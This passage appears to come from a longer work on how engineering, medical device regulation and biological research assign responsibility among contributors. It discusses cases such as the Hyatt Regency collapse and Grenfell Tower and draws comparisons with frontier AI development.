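Overseers have to be both independent and knowledgeable, and Thompson sees that these requirements conflict. Much of what they need to know comes from experience inside the organisation and from friends there, and the more they rely on those friends, the less independent they are. What they learn also depends on how much their friends understand. A data engineer who doesn't know that a filter was meant to remove dangerous material won't mention that it has stopped working, and the overseer may never find out. Naming an overseer reduces what everyone else needs to know, but they still have to be able to recognise a problem in their own work and know whom to tell.

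## How does civil engineering divide responsibility among many contributors?

Civil engineering has had named overseers for over a century, and in the United States the law determines who they are. A hotel or bridge has hundreds of contributors, including people who draft details, cut steel and pour concrete, and most have no engineering licence. The engineer of record is the licensed engineer who seals the design and is responsible for all of it, including the parts other people did.

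### From degree to seal

An American engineer usually starts with a degree from an accredited programme, which includes some ethics. *Engineers' Moral Responsibility* (Jing and Doorn, 2019) notes that the 2018–19 criteria of ABET, the main accrediting body, required graduates to have "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility". To get a licence, the engineer then passes an exam in engineering fundamentals, works under licensed engineers, typically for four years, and passes a second exam in one branch of engineering. A state board grants the licence and can revoke it. The details vary by state.

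Graduates do real design work during the supervised years, and some people keep doing it for a whole career without a licence. Missouri's law, for instance, let unlicensed employees do engineering as long as a licensed engineer directed, supervised and checked it. So unlicensed people can do the work, but someone with a licence has to take responsibility for it.

Missouri engineers are personally responsible for the contents of documents they seal, under the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005). They seal final documents that they prepared, or that others prepared under their immediate personal supervision. The seal carries the engineer's name and licence number and can be an embossing tool, a rubber stamp or a computer image, according to rules published by the Missouri Secretary of State.

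An earlier version of the law, from 1978, made an engineer who sealed any plan responsible for the whole engineering project, unless they attached a signed and sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. It also made it a crime to seal plans that one had neither prepared nor supervised. A company could practise engineering only if it put a named licensed engineer in charge.

Professional societies add their own codes of ethics. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), engineers must hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount. They must work only in areas where they are competent, and may not seal plans on subjects they don't understand. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) has similar rules, and puts public safety ahead of every other duty in its code, including duties to clients. A society can expel a member for a breach,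 but only a state board can revoke a licence.

The rule about competence matters because in most states a licence covers engineering in general, not just the branch in which the engineer took the exam. Engineers therefore largely have to judge for themselves when a job is beyond them.

Most American engineers never get a licence because they don't need one. Many states have an industrial exemption, which lets a manufacturer's employees do engineering on the company's own products without a licence. Common estimates are that about one in five engineers is licensed, though the figure depends on who counts as an engineer. Supporters of the exemption usually argue that the manufacturer is responsible for the product, so the public doesn't need an individual engineer to be responsible too. The National Society of Professional Engineers opposes the exemption and has also called for licensed engineers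 in AI development. Someone who trains models for a technology company is in much the same position as the exempt engineers, since attempts to license software engineers have failed.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways collapsed into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, which had been open for about a year. One walkway had hung directly below the other, and between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988) gives the toll as 114 dead and at least 186 injured. The federal report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang et al., 1982), lists 113 dead, presumably because one of the injured died later.

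In the original design, six steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one. At each level, nuts on the rods held up hollow steel beams that supported the walkway. The rods carried the weight of both walkways, but the connections at each level carried only the walkway at that level. The builders instead used two sets of rods. The first set ended at the fourth floor, and the second hung the lower walkway from the beams of the upper one.

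When two people hang from a rope by their own hands, each person's grip supports only that person. If the lower person grabs the upper one's ankles instead, the rope bears the same weight, but the upper person's hands have to hold up both people. The load on the fourth-floor connections increased in the same way.

Marshall and colleagues tested copies of the connection and pieces of the wreckage. The table gives their figures for one fourth-floor connection in kips (1 kip is 1,000 pounds of force). The strength expected under the city's building code is the design load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.67.

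| Fourth-floor connection | One rod, as designed | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength expected under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Actual strength as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

Smith puts the as-built strength at 31% of what the code required, but this seems to be a misreading. In the investigators' report, 31% is the heaviest load on any of these connections that evening (21.4 kips) as a share of the 68 kips the connection should have been able to bear. The walkways weren't crowded. The investigators estimated that at most 63 people were on the two walkways, and found that dancing would have made no significant difference. At two of the six connections, the estimated strength was less than the weight of the empty walkways. Since the walkways stood for a year, that estimate must have been slightly low,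 but it gives an idea of how little spare strength the connections had.

Even before the rods were changed, the design fell well short of the code, although Marshall and colleagues concluded that it would have held the people who were there that night. A third walkway, which hung separately and never had its rods changed, didn't collapse, but it also fell short of the code and would probably have failed at some point in the building's life.

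### Who proposed, drew, checked and approved the change

Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at G.C.E., was in charge of the structural design. He had never designed anything like these walkways. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, put his seal on the design.

Duncan's drawing showed the connections as if they were finished. It left out some of the load figures from his preliminary sketches, and it didn't show the stiffeners or plates that would have strengthened the beams where the rods went through. Duncan later testified that he had meant the steel fabricator, Havens Steel, to design the connections. Havens assumed they were already designed, so if Duncan's account is right, each firm believed the other had done the calculations.

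Havens then proposed two sets of rods because the single rods were causing problems in fabrication, and Duncan agreed. One of the architects asked Duncan whether the new arrangement was sound, and he said it was, without having done the calculations needed to know. Duncan and Gillum maintained that the architect was asking how the rods would look, but the judges questioned why anyone would consult a structural engineer about that.

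Havens drew the new version in its shop drawings, the detailed drawings a fabricator uses to make the parts, and sent them to G.C.E. for approval. A technician there checked the sizes and materials. He asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Duncan and Gillum approved the drawings. The contractor and the architect also stamped them.

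The technician is the closest person in this case to an ordinary practitioner. His task was only to compare sizes and materials with the design, but he noticed the change that mattered and asked Duncan, who was in charge of the design, about it. This did no good because Duncan hadn't checked the change either. If people like the technician have little responsibility in civil engineering, it is because the licensed engineer is expected to take such questions seriously.

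There were later chances to catch the error. After part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner and architect paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory. According to an October 1979 entry in the architect's log, fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team inspecting the atrium's connections. The entry doesn't include the comment itself, so it may have had nothing to do with the rods.

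### What the seal meant in court

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E. in February 1984. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and found grounds for discipline, and the board revoked all three licences. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988 but reversed one finding, that Gillum had misrepresented the review of the atrium, because the board had never charged him with that.

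Duncan and Gillum's main defence was that fabricators customarily design some steel connections, and that they had relied on Havens to do so. The judges agreed that an engineer may give this work to a fabricator, but did not accept that the responsibility goes with it. Havens's employees appeared to fall under Missouri's industrial exemption, so the board had no power to discipline them. The judges found it "inconceivable" that the legislature had meant to excuse licensed engineers from answering for engineering decisions by people outside the licensing system. Many people can therefore do engineering without a licence, but a licensed engineer has to answer for any of their work that goes into a building.

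Gillum also argued that he had no authority over Havens's staff and couldn't be responsible for drawings they made after he had sealed his own. This objection matters because Porter and colleagues' tests for a fair role, described earlier, include being able to carry it out. But Gillum could do so without giving orders to anyone at Havens, because the shop drawings came to his firm for approval, and its own procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these. He could have refused to approve the drawings, or disclaimed responsibility for them in writing when he sealed the plans. The judges added that an engineer accepts this responsibility in exchange for the right to practise, and that it is what clients pay for.

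The board had to show gross negligence, which the commission defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The judges thought that engineers owe more care when a design could do more harm, so a lapse that would be inattention on a harmless job can count as indifference when people will be walking under the structure.

The judges also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because the breach was complete, at the latest, once the faulty design went into the building with their approval. The mistakes didn't each have to be grossly negligent, because the judges looked at the engineers' conduct as a whole. As with the Therac-25, any one mistake might have done no harm without the others. The engineer who holds the seal therefore can't use the fact that the disaster took several people's mistakes as a defense.

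Making one engineer responsible for a design works partly because one person can check it. If Duncan had sketched the connection with all its parts in place, as engineers normally do, he could have seen that the stiffeners were missing and that the load had doubled. Nobody at an AI company can check a whole frontier model like that. A legally required seal would settle who took the blame, but the person sealing the model might know little more than anyone else about whether it was safe.

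### Grenfell Tower

England has no general equivalent of the American seal. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the tower in panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, finds fault with nearly every organisation involved. Manufacturers had misled their customers about how the cladding and insulation performed in fire tests, and certifiers had vouched for products they hadn't examined properly. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor didn't understand the fire regulations well enough. The local council's building inspectors passed the work. Central government had known about the dangers of this kind of cladding for years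 and had failed to act. Those who chose the materials for the outside wall each thought somebody else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe.

Exova, the project's fire engineering consultancy, was the firm closest to the Hyatt engineers' position. Exova wrote in its fire safety strategy that a later version would confirm how the work affected the way fire might spread up the outside of the building. It never produced that version, and the project went ahead without it. Construction Management's *Will Grenfell fire engineer recommendation fix the competence problem* reports that the inquiry concluded Exova's work "fell a long way short" of what a reasonably competent fire engineer would have done. The article also notes that not everyone who claims to be a fire engineer is competent.

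Thouria Istephan, an architect on the inquiry's panel, said that people in construction who don't feel the weight of their responsibility for safety are "in the wrong job". RIBA's *Grenfell Report 2024* (2024), from the British architects' institute, says that this resonated deeply in the industry. Her statement is hard to disagree with, but people can sincerely feel responsible for safety and still assume that the fire engineer has dealt with the cladding, so that feeling alone would not have got Exova's strategy finished.

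A seal might have helped, because if the law had required a licensed fire engineer to seal a finished fire strategy before work began, somebody would have had to finish the strategy or refuse to seal it. A seal would have done less to stop the manufacturers, since an honest engineer who trusted their misleading test results could have sealed a dangerous wall. It also wouldn't have corrected the government's guidance.

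The inquiry recommended that the law recognise and protect the profession of fire engineer, with an independent body to set standards, keep a register and regulate members' conduct. It wanted a registered fire engineer to write a safety strategy for every high-rise block of flats and other higher-risk building before construction or refurbishment began. It also recommended licences for principal contractors, the firms in charge of construction on such buildings. A director or senior manager of the contractor would have to promise personally to take all reasonable care that the finished building was safe. This is fairly close to the American idea of a named person who is responsible for a building, though the person making the promise would be a manager and might not be an engineer.

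The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle, but progress has been slow. The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026), a progress report from February, lists 12 of 61 recommendations as complete, including some from the inquiry's first phase. An expert panel has written a statement of what a competent fire engineer should know, and 35 universities and colleges have adopted it. The ministry planned a 2026 public consultation on regulating the profession, with new courses from 2027 and legislation between 2027 and 2029, "when parliamentary time allows". On that timetable, fire engineering is still unregulated in late 2026, more than nine years after the fire. Licences for principal contractors are due over the same period as the fire engineering reforms.

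The compulsory fire safety strategy may take longer, or may not happen in that form. The ministry is considering other ways to strengthen the rules, and it has tied the requirement to the supply of competent fire engineers, which it expects to take years to build up. If only registered engineers could write the strategies and there weren't enough of them, a lot of building work would have to stop, including replacing dangerous cladding.

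### Harm that no single structure causes

Investigators could trace the harm at both the Hyatt and Grenfell to particular drawings and materials. Jing and Doorn observe that engineers typically work in groups and that long causal chains separate their decisions from the effects, which are often uncertain. Climate change is an extreme case. An engineer can seal the drawings for an office block that stands safely for a century, and producing its concrete and steel will still have warmed the planet a little.

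Lawlor and Morley (2017), in *Climate Change and Professional Responsibility*, propose that engineering institutions adopt a declaration on climate change similar to the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 for research on human subjects. The Helsinki declaration held doctors to higher standards than the laws of individual countries did. It had no legal force at first, but several countries have since written it into law. The engineers' declaration would be backed by the penalties that professional institutions already use, which range from a warning or a fine to the loss of chartered status, the senior British qualification.

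They think engineers are well placed to do this because most greenhouse gas emissions come from industries that engineers make possible. They cite Richard Heede's finding that 90 entities, nearly all of them producers of fossil fuels or cement, account for almost two-thirds of historic carbon dioxide and methane emissions. Addressing climate change also requires people to act together, and a self-regulating profession already has a way to bind its members to a common rule.

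Lawlor and Morley argue that if a set of rules would reduce the danger of floods or droughts, institutions can punish an engineer for breaking them without proving that the breach hurt anyone, as regulators already do with pollution. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can trace a particular flood or drought to a particular engineer. It also avoids much of the difficulty about tiny contributions, because the offence is breaking the rule. Smith likewise held that the board could have disciplined the Hyatt engineers even if the walkways had stayed up.

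Deciding what the rules should be is harder. Lawlor and Morley want some vague principles and some specific prohibitions, and driving laws show why both are useful. Most American states have no law against driving blindfolded and don't need one, because they have laws against reckless driving. A precise alcohol limit also helps people interpret the vaguer law, since anything at least as dangerous as driving drunk is presumably reckless too. To start the debate, Lawlor and Morley tentatively suggest banning engineers from work on new coal mines and oil drilling, and restricting the use of concrete where there are good alternatives.

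The codes mostly state environmental duties in vague terms. Under the British engineering institutions' statement of principles, as Lawlor and Morley quote it, engineers should "minimise and justify" harm to the environment for present and future generations. ASCE's code, rewritten in 2020, requires members to follow the principles of sustainable development and ranks duties to the natural and built environment above duties to clients and employers. NSPE's code only encourages engineers to follow those principles. None of these documents gives a figure that an engineer could check a design against.

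The engineer's seal doesn't cover climate change, mainly because the law usually sets no limit on a design's emissions. Duncan was in breach because the building code implied a strength of 33.9 kips for each original connection and his had about 20.5. An engineer who specifies more concrete than necessary has usually broken no such limit, and a licensing board would struggle to show conscious indifference to a duty that nobody has defined. Legislators can change this by setting a limit. Denmark, for example, has capped the lifetime emissions of large new buildings since 2023, and an engineer can check a design against a cap much as they would against a required strength. The people who set the cap have already judged what the climate can bear, so the engineer doesn't have to. Frontier AI has no agreed limit on how much risk a model may carry, so an engineer asked to seal a model would have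 nothing comparable to check it against.

A declaration enforced only by the profession would also miss many of the people who matter most. Lawlor and Morley acknowledge that economic competition is a bigger problem in engineering than in medical research. In Britain, an engineer who loses chartered status can still do most kinds of engineering, so an oil company could hire someone without it. In the United States, many engineers at industrial companies work under an exemption and have no licence to lose. A legal cap on a building's emissions doesn't have this gap, because it applies whoever designed the building.

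## How do medical devices and biological research divide it?

The engineers who design pacemakers and hospital pumps rarely put a professional engineer's seal on their work. In the United States, most of them work under the industrial exemption from licensing, and the law puts the main duty on the manufacturer, which must run a documented process for finding out how its product could hurt someone. Each employee has a much smaller duty, mostly to know what can go wrong if they do their own job badly. Biological research has a similar arrangement, with universities and their review committees in the manufacturer's place.

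### From a silent alarm to an injured patient

Device makers in most countries follow ISO 14971, an international standard. The standard, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which someone or something is exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

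An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. In a hypothetical case, a pump is giving someone in intensive care a drug that keeps up their blood pressure. The tube kinks and the drug stops flowing. The pump should sound an alarm, but its speaker is broken, so no nurse comes. The hazard is the interruption in the drug's flow. The hazardous situation is that a patient who depends on the drug is going without it and nobody knows. The harm is brain damage from low blood pressure.

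The broken speaker is a link in the chain of events and can't injure anyone by itself. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide, notes that manufacturers often get confused about this, because a wrong display or manual can't hurt anyone directly either. Much software also does harm only through what people or machines do with its output.

*Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains the standard's six-step process for manufacturers. The company first writes a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. ISO 14971 requires objective criteria but gives no figures, so top management has to set a policy that takes account of regulations, other standards and the state of the art. Suppose this company will accept one serious injury from a silent alarm per 100 million infusions.

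The next step is to assess the risk, here with made-up figures. The tube blocks in one infusion in 1,000, and the speaker fails in one of every 500 blockages, so the hazardous situation arises once in 500,000 infusions. A nurse happens to notice in time in three out of four of these cases, which leaves one serious injury in 2 million infusions. That rate is 50 times the company's limit.

The company then has to control the risk. ISO 14971 gives an order of preference: make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and instructions last. A tube that couldn't kink would be best, but the company may not make the tubes. So it adds a backup buzzer that fails one time in 100, which seems to bring the risk down to one injury in 200 million infusions.

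That calculation assumes the speaker and the buzzer fail independently. If a tenth of the speaker's failures come from a power fault that also silences the buzzer, the backup is much less useful. The table assumes hospitals give two million of these infusions a year.

| Design | Chance of serious injury per infusion | Expected injuries per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker only | 1 in 2 million | 1 | No |
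| Independent backup buzzer | 1 in 200 million | 0.01 | Yes |
| Buzzer that shares a power fault | About 1 in 18 million | About 0.11 | No |

The engineer who laid out the power supply may never have thought of it as part of the alarm. The company also has to check whether a control creates new risks. A more sensitive alarm, for example, will go off more often for no reason, and nurses may start to silence it.

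Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. In the fourth step, the company judges the residual risk of the whole device, since many small risks can add up to a large one. Before selling the pump, it checks whether it has carried out the plan, and afterwards it collects complaints and other information from hospitals. If these show that speakers fail twice as often as expected, the engineers have to recalculate the risk.

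When nobody can estimate a probability, as is common with software faults, the standard requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use those to decide what to control. This rule is sensible for a pump, where the worst outcome is bad but limited. It would be much harder to apply to a frontier model, because the list would include catastrophes.

The process also depends on the company being honest with itself. Van Vroonhoven stresses that management must give staff the training, tools and time for this work, and that a coloured chart of probability against severity is not a set of criteria. But the people who set the limit also want to sell the pump, so outside regulators still have to check their work.

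### Telling people what their own mistakes can do

For almost thirty years, American law also specified what individual workers should know. Under section 820.25 of the device rules, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a manufacturer had to train its staff to do their jobs and tell them which device defects could result from doing those jobs badly. It also had to make the people who verified and validated devices aware of the defects and errors they might encounter in their work, according to FindLaw's *§ 21.820.25 Personnel* (2025).

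Someone who solders the buzzer onto a circuit board would have to learn that a bad joint can come loose, that the alarm may then stay silent, and that a patient could be injured. She wouldn't need to know how the drug works or how likely the tube is to kink. The rule required little knowledge, and an inspector could check it by asking her. It also required employers to inform workers, so workers didn't have to guess which risks to read about.

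This wording is no longer in force. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, replaced its old rule on 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*. The sections that included 820.25 are now empty in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the government's continuously updated online copy of the rules. Manufacturers must now follow ISO 13485, an international standard for device companies' quality systems.

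The matching part of ISO 13485, clause 6.2, requires companies to make sure that their staff are competent and know why their activities matter and how they contribute to the company's quality objectives. It also requires companies to evaluate whether their training worked, which section 820.25 did not. But the clause doesn't mention defects, so an employer could perhaps satisfy it by telling the solderer that good joints help the company make reliable pumps, without mentioning the patient.

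When the FDA issued the new rule, it described the old and new requirements as substantially similar taken as a whole. A spokesperson told RAPS, in *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2-year transition*, that the new rule makes risk management part of the whole quality system, whereas the old one addressed it explicitly in the section on design. The change probably improves the company's process, but the old sentence was clearer for the individual worker and is the better model for anyone writing a similar rule for another industry.

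If a manufacturer breaks the new rule, its device is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against the device and any person responsible for the failure, usually someone senior. In *United States v. Park* (1975), a case under the same statute, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem, even though he had delegated the cleaning to others.

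The rule doesn't apply to companies that only make components, and it counts software as a component. So it presumably doesn't cover a developer whose general-purpose model is used in someone else's diagnostic device. The device maker has to check what it buys, much as the Hyatt engineers had to check the fabricator's drawings. That check works only if the device maker can find out enough about the component.

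### A named person inside the company

Article 15 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since 2021, also requires every manufacturer to have at least one named person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs either a relevant degree and a year's experience in device regulation or quality systems, or four years of such experience. A company with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover can use an outsider if that person is permanently and continuously available.

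The responsible person must ensure that the manufacturer checks each device properly before release, keeps its technical documents up to date, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents. If several people share the job, the manufacturer must write down who is responsible for what. Article 15 also forbids the manufacturer from disadvantaging the person for doing the job properly.

This role is weaker than the engineer of record's. The responsible person makes sure that somebody checked the pump's alarm, but doesn't have to redo the calculation or vouch for the design. One person can do that even for a product too complicated for anyone to check alone, such as a frontier model. The role also resembles Thompson's idea of a dedicated overseer, with the same conflict between independence and inside knowledge, since the overseer is usually an employee.

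The scandal that helped bring about the regulation shows how serious this conflict can be. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The inspection firm TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth from the inspectors. Many people at the company must have known about the silicone, so raising awareness would have achieved little. They needed someone to report it to, and a compliance officer who answered to Mas might have had trouble acting on a report.

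In 2004 the Biomedical Engineering Society, an American professional body, adopted a code of ethics under which members should use their skills for the safety, health and welfare of the public. Those involved in health care should treat patients' rights as their primary concern and consider the larger consequences of their work for the cost, availability and delivery of care. These duties are broader than anything in section 820.25, which did not require a solderer to consider whether poor hospitals could afford the pump. But most biomedical engineers in industry need no licence, so the code has little force.

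### Who reviews research

In research, the institution takes on much of the responsibility through committees. *Request for Comment* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, names three kinds of committee as the foundations of oversight. Institutional review boards protect human participants, animal care committees protect laboratory animals, and biosafety committees try to keep dangerous organisms inside the laboratory.

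Review boards spread in the United States after the press revealed in 1972 that the Public Health Service had for forty years watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Alabama without treating them. Congress then passed a law requiring boards at institutions that received federal research money. Under current federal rules, a board has at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board, rather than the researcher, decides whether a study keeps risks to participants as low as it reasonably can, whether the likely benefits justify those risks, and whether people understand what they are agreeing to.

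Biosafety committees work similarly but have had a narrower remit. NIH (2026) says its current guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at institutions it supports. A draft policy from August 2026 would extend them to all known or potential biohazards, including natural disease agents and toxins. Institutions would have to give a written assurance that they will comply, and NIH would approve these assurances for four years at a time.

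Individual researchers also have to take courses in the responsible conduct of research. In 2009 NIH told the trainees it supports to take at least eight hours of instruction, with substantial face-to-face discussion, and to repeat it at each stage of their careers and at least every four years. The National Science Foundation also requires training, and in 2023 it expanded the requirement to include senior staff as well as students and postdoctoral researchers. Typical topics are authorship, conflicts of interest, data management and the treatment of research subjects. NIH's list also included the effects of research on society and the environment, as one topic among many. The evidence that these courses change what people do is mixed.

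### Research that somebody could misuse

Dual-use research is work done for a good purpose that somebody could misuse to cause serious harm. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine to control mice reported that they had added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and some that the scientists had vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and people worried that somebody might try the same thing with a human virus.

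American rules from 2012 and 2014 required extra review for certain experiments on 15 listed agents and toxins, which did not include mousepox. A broader policy from 2024 brought dual-use research and work on enhanced pathogens into a single system. Institutions had prepared for it to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, the White House issued an executive order giving its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

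The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. The policy also bans funding for research involving countries or entities of concern. A new national body must review any research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function work before it can go ahead.

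The policy divides responsibility among three parties:

- The principal investigator, who leads the project, must declare in writing whether the work meets the definition, keep checking as it proceeds, and ensure that laboratory staff have proper training. If the work may have crossed the line, the investigator must stop and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.
- The institution must run yearly training, set up a review committee of at least five experts if it does potentially dangerous work, and name an official who certifies applications under penalty of law.
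- The funder must check the declarations, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of those in which investigators said there was nothing to report.

Institutions and individuals can each lose federal money and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the government may treat an employee's violation as the employer's. An investigator can be penalised for failing to *recognise* that the research has become dangerous, which is close to punishing culpable ignorance. This is stricter than anything in the device rules, which require employers to tell workers what to look for.

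Whether the policy is fair depends partly on how well researchers can tell what it covers. It replaces lists of agents with a judgement about risk. Research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This could catch another case like the mousepox experiment, but two competent biologists might disagree about a particular experiment. A list is much clearer, but it misses whatever its writers didn't think of. Porter and colleagues' test that a duty be clearly stated favours the list, though it is hard to see how any rule could be perfectly clear and also cover surprises.

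The American Society for Microbiology has a different objection, that the banned categories are too broad and that losing this research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

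Much of the system isn't running yet. Agencies had 120 days, or until mid-November, to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all flagged projects on hold until the agency has set its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance and listed the draft biosafety policy as under consideration. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up the yearly training.

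The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines take a gentler approach. They are ten voluntary principles that institutions and governments can use to write their own codes of conduct. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, published them in 2021 after consulting scientists from about twenty countries. Under these principles, scientists should know that others could use biology to make weapons. They should also think about misuse at every stage of a project, take regular ethics training and weigh the risks when they publish.

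Under the guidelines, institutions should also watch for possible misuse and make sure that nobody uses their equipment or expertise to cause harm. The guidelines call for training staff at all levels, from technicians to the head of the laboratory, but don't specify what a technician should learn. A biologist could agree with all ten principles and still not know whether her own experiment was a problem. Because the guidelines are voluntary, whether anyone helps her find out depends on where she works.

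### How many scientists had heard of it

All of this assumes that scientists know the problem exists. Starting in 2004, Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, two British researchers who study biological weapons and their control, ran seminars in university departments to find out whether they did. They presented real cases and asked whether scientists should do such experiments and how they should communicate the results. The first series consisted of about two dozen seminars in Britain with roughly 600 participants.

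Dando and Rappert found little evidence that the participants saw bioterrorism or biological weapons as a substantial threat, or thought that life science research contributed to one. Few seemed familiar with the debate about dual-use research, or with the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Dando and Rappert later ran the seminars in more than a dozen countries and found much the same lack of awareness.

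The seminars weren't surveys, so participants who kept quiet may have known more than they let on. Some may also have heard of the issue and decided it was overblown. Still, neither possibility easily explains their unfamiliarity with the treaty. A lack of teaching seems to have been part of the reason. When Giulio Mancini and James Revill looked at life science degrees at 57 European universities in 2008, they found a dedicated biosecurity module at only three, and it was optional at all of them.

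A 2009 survey by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science was somewhat more encouraging. About 15% of the respondents had changed something about their work because of dual-use concerns, for example by avoiding a project or a collaboration. Most of them did this without being required to. The true share was very likely lower, because roughly four in five of the scientists who received the questionnaire didn't answer it, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject.

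More recent work suggests that the gap has persisted. In 2022 the World Health Organization, in its global framework for responsible life science research, called the widespread lack of awareness a chronic and fundamental challenge. That year Vinke, Rais and Millett described a "dual-use education gap" among researchers who don't work with pathogens, whose training is less likely to cover misuse at all. No one has repeated a large representative survey over time, so it is unclear how much awareness has improved since Dando and Rappert began their work. The continued complaints are still discouraging, because biologists have had a treaty, several government policies and much publicity, and their field is much older than frontier AI.

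### What the committees don't see

Most American research oversight is a condition of funding, so it misses a lot of private work. NIH's biosafety guidelines apply to institutions that take its money. The July 2026 policy goes a little further by requiring funded institutions to look for and report dangerous research that others fund. But it only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to set up similar oversight, and it acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation. Some laws apply to everyone, including the rules on who may hold the most dangerous pathogens.

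A 2012 Facebook experiment shows this gap. For a week, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would affect their mood. Researchers at Cornell University helped design the study and write it up, but Cornell's review board decided that it didn't need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment. Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules. The leading AI companies are also mainly privately funded, so a system that relied on research grants would miss most of their staff.

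Review can also become a formality. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a surgical gel called Adhesiabloc, a company to make it, and a doctor to lead a study in which it would be poured into patients' abdomens after operations. They submitted the study to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it, but Coast IRB approved it unanimously. The case shows that a researcher can have an approved form without anyone having thought hard about the risk, though one fake study can't show how common this is. The new gain-of-function declarations could easily become a formality too, since most biologists will tick "no" every time and nearly all of them will be right.

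Some harms from research fall outside what any committee reviews. Under federal rules, review boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This is sensible, because a board that could block studies over their political implications could do real damage to science. But it also means a board can approve a study because it is safe for participants, even if its results are dangerous to everyone else. Biosafety committees mainly assess whether an organism could escape, which has little to do with whether a published method could be misused. The July policy bans purely computational research only if it involves an entity of concern, and it leaves a government group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

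In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, described an experiment with a machine learning model that proposed new drug molecules and penalised toxic ones. For a conference on the misuse of science, they changed the model to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that they predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and many that weren't in their data. The experiment involved no human participants, animals or organisms that could escape, so none of the three kinds of committee would have had anything to review.

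They had spent years using computers to find medicines, and some of their work even concerned neurotoxins, but they said they had never considered that someone could misuse their models until the invitation. They didn't make any of the molecules, and a list of chemical structures is not yet a weapon. Still, they concluded that universities should extend ethics training beyond the natural sciences, particularly to computing students, so that these students learn about the misuse of AI early in their careers.

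## Why did software engineering take a different path?

Software engineering is the established profession closest to machine learning, and many machine learning practitioners trained in it. It has codes of ethics, but hardly anyone needs a licence to write software, even software that controls a radiation machine. This is partly because, when software hurts someone, it is unusually easy for everyone involved to avoid responsibility.

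### Four barriers to accountability

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited them in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

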